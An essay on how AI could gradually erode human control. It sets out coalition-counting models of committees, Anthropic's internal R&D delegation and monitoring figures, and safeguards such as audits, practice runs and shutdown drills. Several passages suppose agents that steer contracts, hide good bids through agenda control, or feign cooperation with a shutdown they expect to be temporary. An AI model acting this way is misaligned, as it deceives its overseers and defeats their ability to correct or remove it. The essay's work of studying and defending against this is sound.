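Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments need workers, soldiers and clerks, which gives rulers a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. They argue that AI weakens this reliance on people, as well as deliberate controls such as voting. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI agents ran the government's offices, a government could ignore a general strike. Making every agent obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because thousands of obedient agents could still leave the government with no need for most people.

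Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that speeds the process up. People who lose jobs or influence often organise, and their opposition can slow a technology down or change how others use it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people must still decide to walk through. The American polls on AI suggest that many people would rather not. But Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict. Opposition also has to come early enough, because strikes work only while employers still need the workers.

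Power may not depend on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. But retired people rely on human officials to count those votes honestly. The evidence from oil wealth is also mixed. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are authoritarian, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI wealth has similar effects, countries that have strong institutions before it arrives will have the best chance of keeping them.

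Rivals could also agree to keep people in charge, which would remove the penalty for doing so. The agreement would have to cover almost all competitors, and they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he knows of no good solution.

### Counting the humans a decision still needs

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how far such a process has gone. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles the outcome, and it is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are humans or AI systems.

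Take a five-member contracts committee that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of these. The counts change as AI members replace humans one at a time:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only | Fewest humans a decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
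| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The third replacement matters most. With two AI members, the three humans can still pass anything they all agree on, including a motion to dismiss the AI members. With three, the humans need at least one AI member's vote to pass anything, and the AI members can pass whatever they all agree on by themselves. Yet the average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with every replacement, so someone who tracked only that average would get no warning that the third one ends the humans' majority.

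AI members gain influence sooner if they are copies of one model and always vote together. Suppose each human is equally likely to vote either way. A single AI member is on the winning side about 69% of the time, the same as any human on the original committee. Two that vote together win 87.5% of the time, because they lose only if all three humans oppose them. Three always win, so they are the only minimal coalition and decide everything, as in the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, even though two humans remain on the committee.

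Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of human votes to pass high-stakes decisions. If the committee required two human votes for every decision, the three AI members could no longer act alone, and the two remaining humans could block new decisions. But the humans couldn't dismiss an AI member unless another AI voted with them. To take power back, they would need a separate rule that the human members alone can remove the AI members.

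The table can also overstate human control. If a member approves whatever an AI recommends, the table still counts that vote as human. An AI can also control a committee's agenda without a seat on it. Suppose an agent cuts 40 bids to a shortlist of three for a committee of five humans. All ten minimal coalitions are made up of humans, but none of them can choose any of the 37 bids that the members never see.

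The city can check for this by having an officer read some of the discarded bids. If the agent wrongly drops two good bids from each contract, an officer who reads a random five of the 37 discarded bids has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of them. Over ten contracts, the chance rises to 95%, provided the officer recognises a good bid.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Fewer overrides can mean the AI's advice has improved, so auditors also have to count the errors that get through. Suppose officers used to reject 12% of an agent's proposals and now reject 2%. If 12% of the proposals are still bad, the officers are approving at least 10 bad proposals in every 100.

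### Leading a task and holding authority

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these figures as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

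The exact share is uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Written records may also miss decisions made in conversation. These problems make it hard to compare 26% with another company's figure, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise since February.

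The scale measures who does the work, so it doesn't show who has authority over it. Even if Claude leads every task in a project, a person can still choose the project, reject the result or cancel everything. That puts Claude closest to the executor level in the city example. An agent that only decided which projects got computing power would lead few tasks but have a great deal of authority. To measure authority, Anthropic would have to record who chose each project, how often people rejected Claude's work and whether they could have finished the project without Claude.

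METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that human researchers remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Even if AI accounts for only half of it, a developer without that help would need about 16 months to match a year of Anthropic's progress, which gives rivals a strong reason to delegate work to AI as well.

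Competition also makes the delegation harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Much of the supervision is automated too. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million through it. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, but they could not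 do the monitoring by hand if the automated systems failed.

### Lost skills

People who stop doing a job may eventually be unable to take it back. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model in which good decisions require both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case. People who study their own cases also add to the shared knowledge. An AI agent that supplies good answers gives them less reason to study, so the shared knowledge shrinks.

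In the model the MIT Stone Center describes, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, but when agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gains. If that knowledge falls below a critical level, it may not recover. This result is theoretical, and the evidence from workplaces is still mostly people's own impressions. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that many of the 132 engineers Anthropic surveyed about their work worried about losing deeper coding skills, and that employees often took questions to Claude that they might have asked a colleague.

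A city can test its officers' skills with practice runs in which they award randomly chosen contracts without AI. It then compares the time taken and the number of mistakes with earlier years. The US aviation regulator raised a similar concern in 2013, when it urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from trouble.

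Practice runs can show that officers still have the skills, but not that there are enough officers. Suppose each contract takes 30 hours and four officers have 30 hours a week each. They can award four contracts a week, so if the city needs eight, it will be 40 behind after ten weeks. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping both expertise and working institutions. For the city, that means keeping enough trained officers to award at least the contracts it can't postpone.

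### Speed

Officials can't stop a decision if it takes effect before they read it. *AI as Strategist*, which reports on experiments with AI models acting as strategists, warns that human decision-makers may become "helpless observers" when agents exchange dozens of moves a day. The paper calls its evidence anecdotal because it covers only a few models and scenarios.

The check is to compare the time people have to review an agent's decisions with the time they need. If an agent makes 300 purchases a day and an officer needs ten minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. One officer working eight hours can review 16% of the purchases. The city could let small purchases go through and hold every contract above $1 million for five working days so that an officer has time to stop it.

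Waiting is a bigger disadvantage where rivals act within seconds, as in financial trading, but people can set limits in advance. For most of the trading day, for example, American stock exchanges will halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. A halt is useful only if somebody understands what went wrong and has the authority to act on it.

### Dependence

Even a city with skilled officers may keep a bad agent because replacing it costs too much. Suppose the agent saves $12 million a year and replacing it would cost $30 million. Over five years, dismissing it would cost the city $90 million, made up of $60 million in lost savings and the $30 million replacement. The city would lose less by keeping the agent even if it steered almost $18 million a year to the wrong firms. If replacing it cost only $5 million, that threshold would fall to $13 million a year.

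The council should therefore ask every year for an estimate of what it would cost to stop using the agent and a list of the other systems that would stop working without it. The council can keep that cost down by owning its records in a format that other software can read and by having a second supplier ready, preferably one that uses a different model.

With an expiry date, the agent's authority would end after, say, two years unless the council voted to renew it. This works well against arrangements that continue only because everyone has forgotten them, but less well when the council depends on the agent. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A council with no working purchasing office would probably renew too. It should hold practice runs before each renewal and vote on all the delegated tasks at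 once, so that somebody considers how much has been delegated overall.

### Officials who benefit

The people with the right to take power back may not want to. A mayor can blame an agent for unpopular contracts, and a purchasing director may hope for a job with the vendor. In the coups Forethought describes, the new rulers could replace even their own supporters with AI systems, so they would have little reason to restore anyone else's power.

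To check for this, an assessor can list everyone who could start ending the arrangement and what each would lose if it ended. If they would all lose something, the city shouldn't count on them to act, however simple the procedure is. The city could also let people who don't benefit from the arrangement start the process. For example, a third of the councillors, the city auditor or a petition from 5% of voters could force a public vote. The law could also require enough human soldiers, police and election officials for their refusal of an unlawful order to be effective, as it was when German civil servants resisted Kapp in 1920.

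These safeguards cost money, so a city or company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. A national law requiring all cities and companies to keep a minimum number of trained staff would remove much of that disadvantage against domestic rivals, though not foreign ones.

The city could test its safeguards together by switching the agent off for one week a year, without warning the staff or the vendor. It would learn whether the shutdown order works, which other systems fail and whether officers can award urgent contracts themselves. It would learn less about how a ruthless agent would act if the city removed it permanently, because such an agent has good reason to cooperate with a shutdown it predicts will be temporary.
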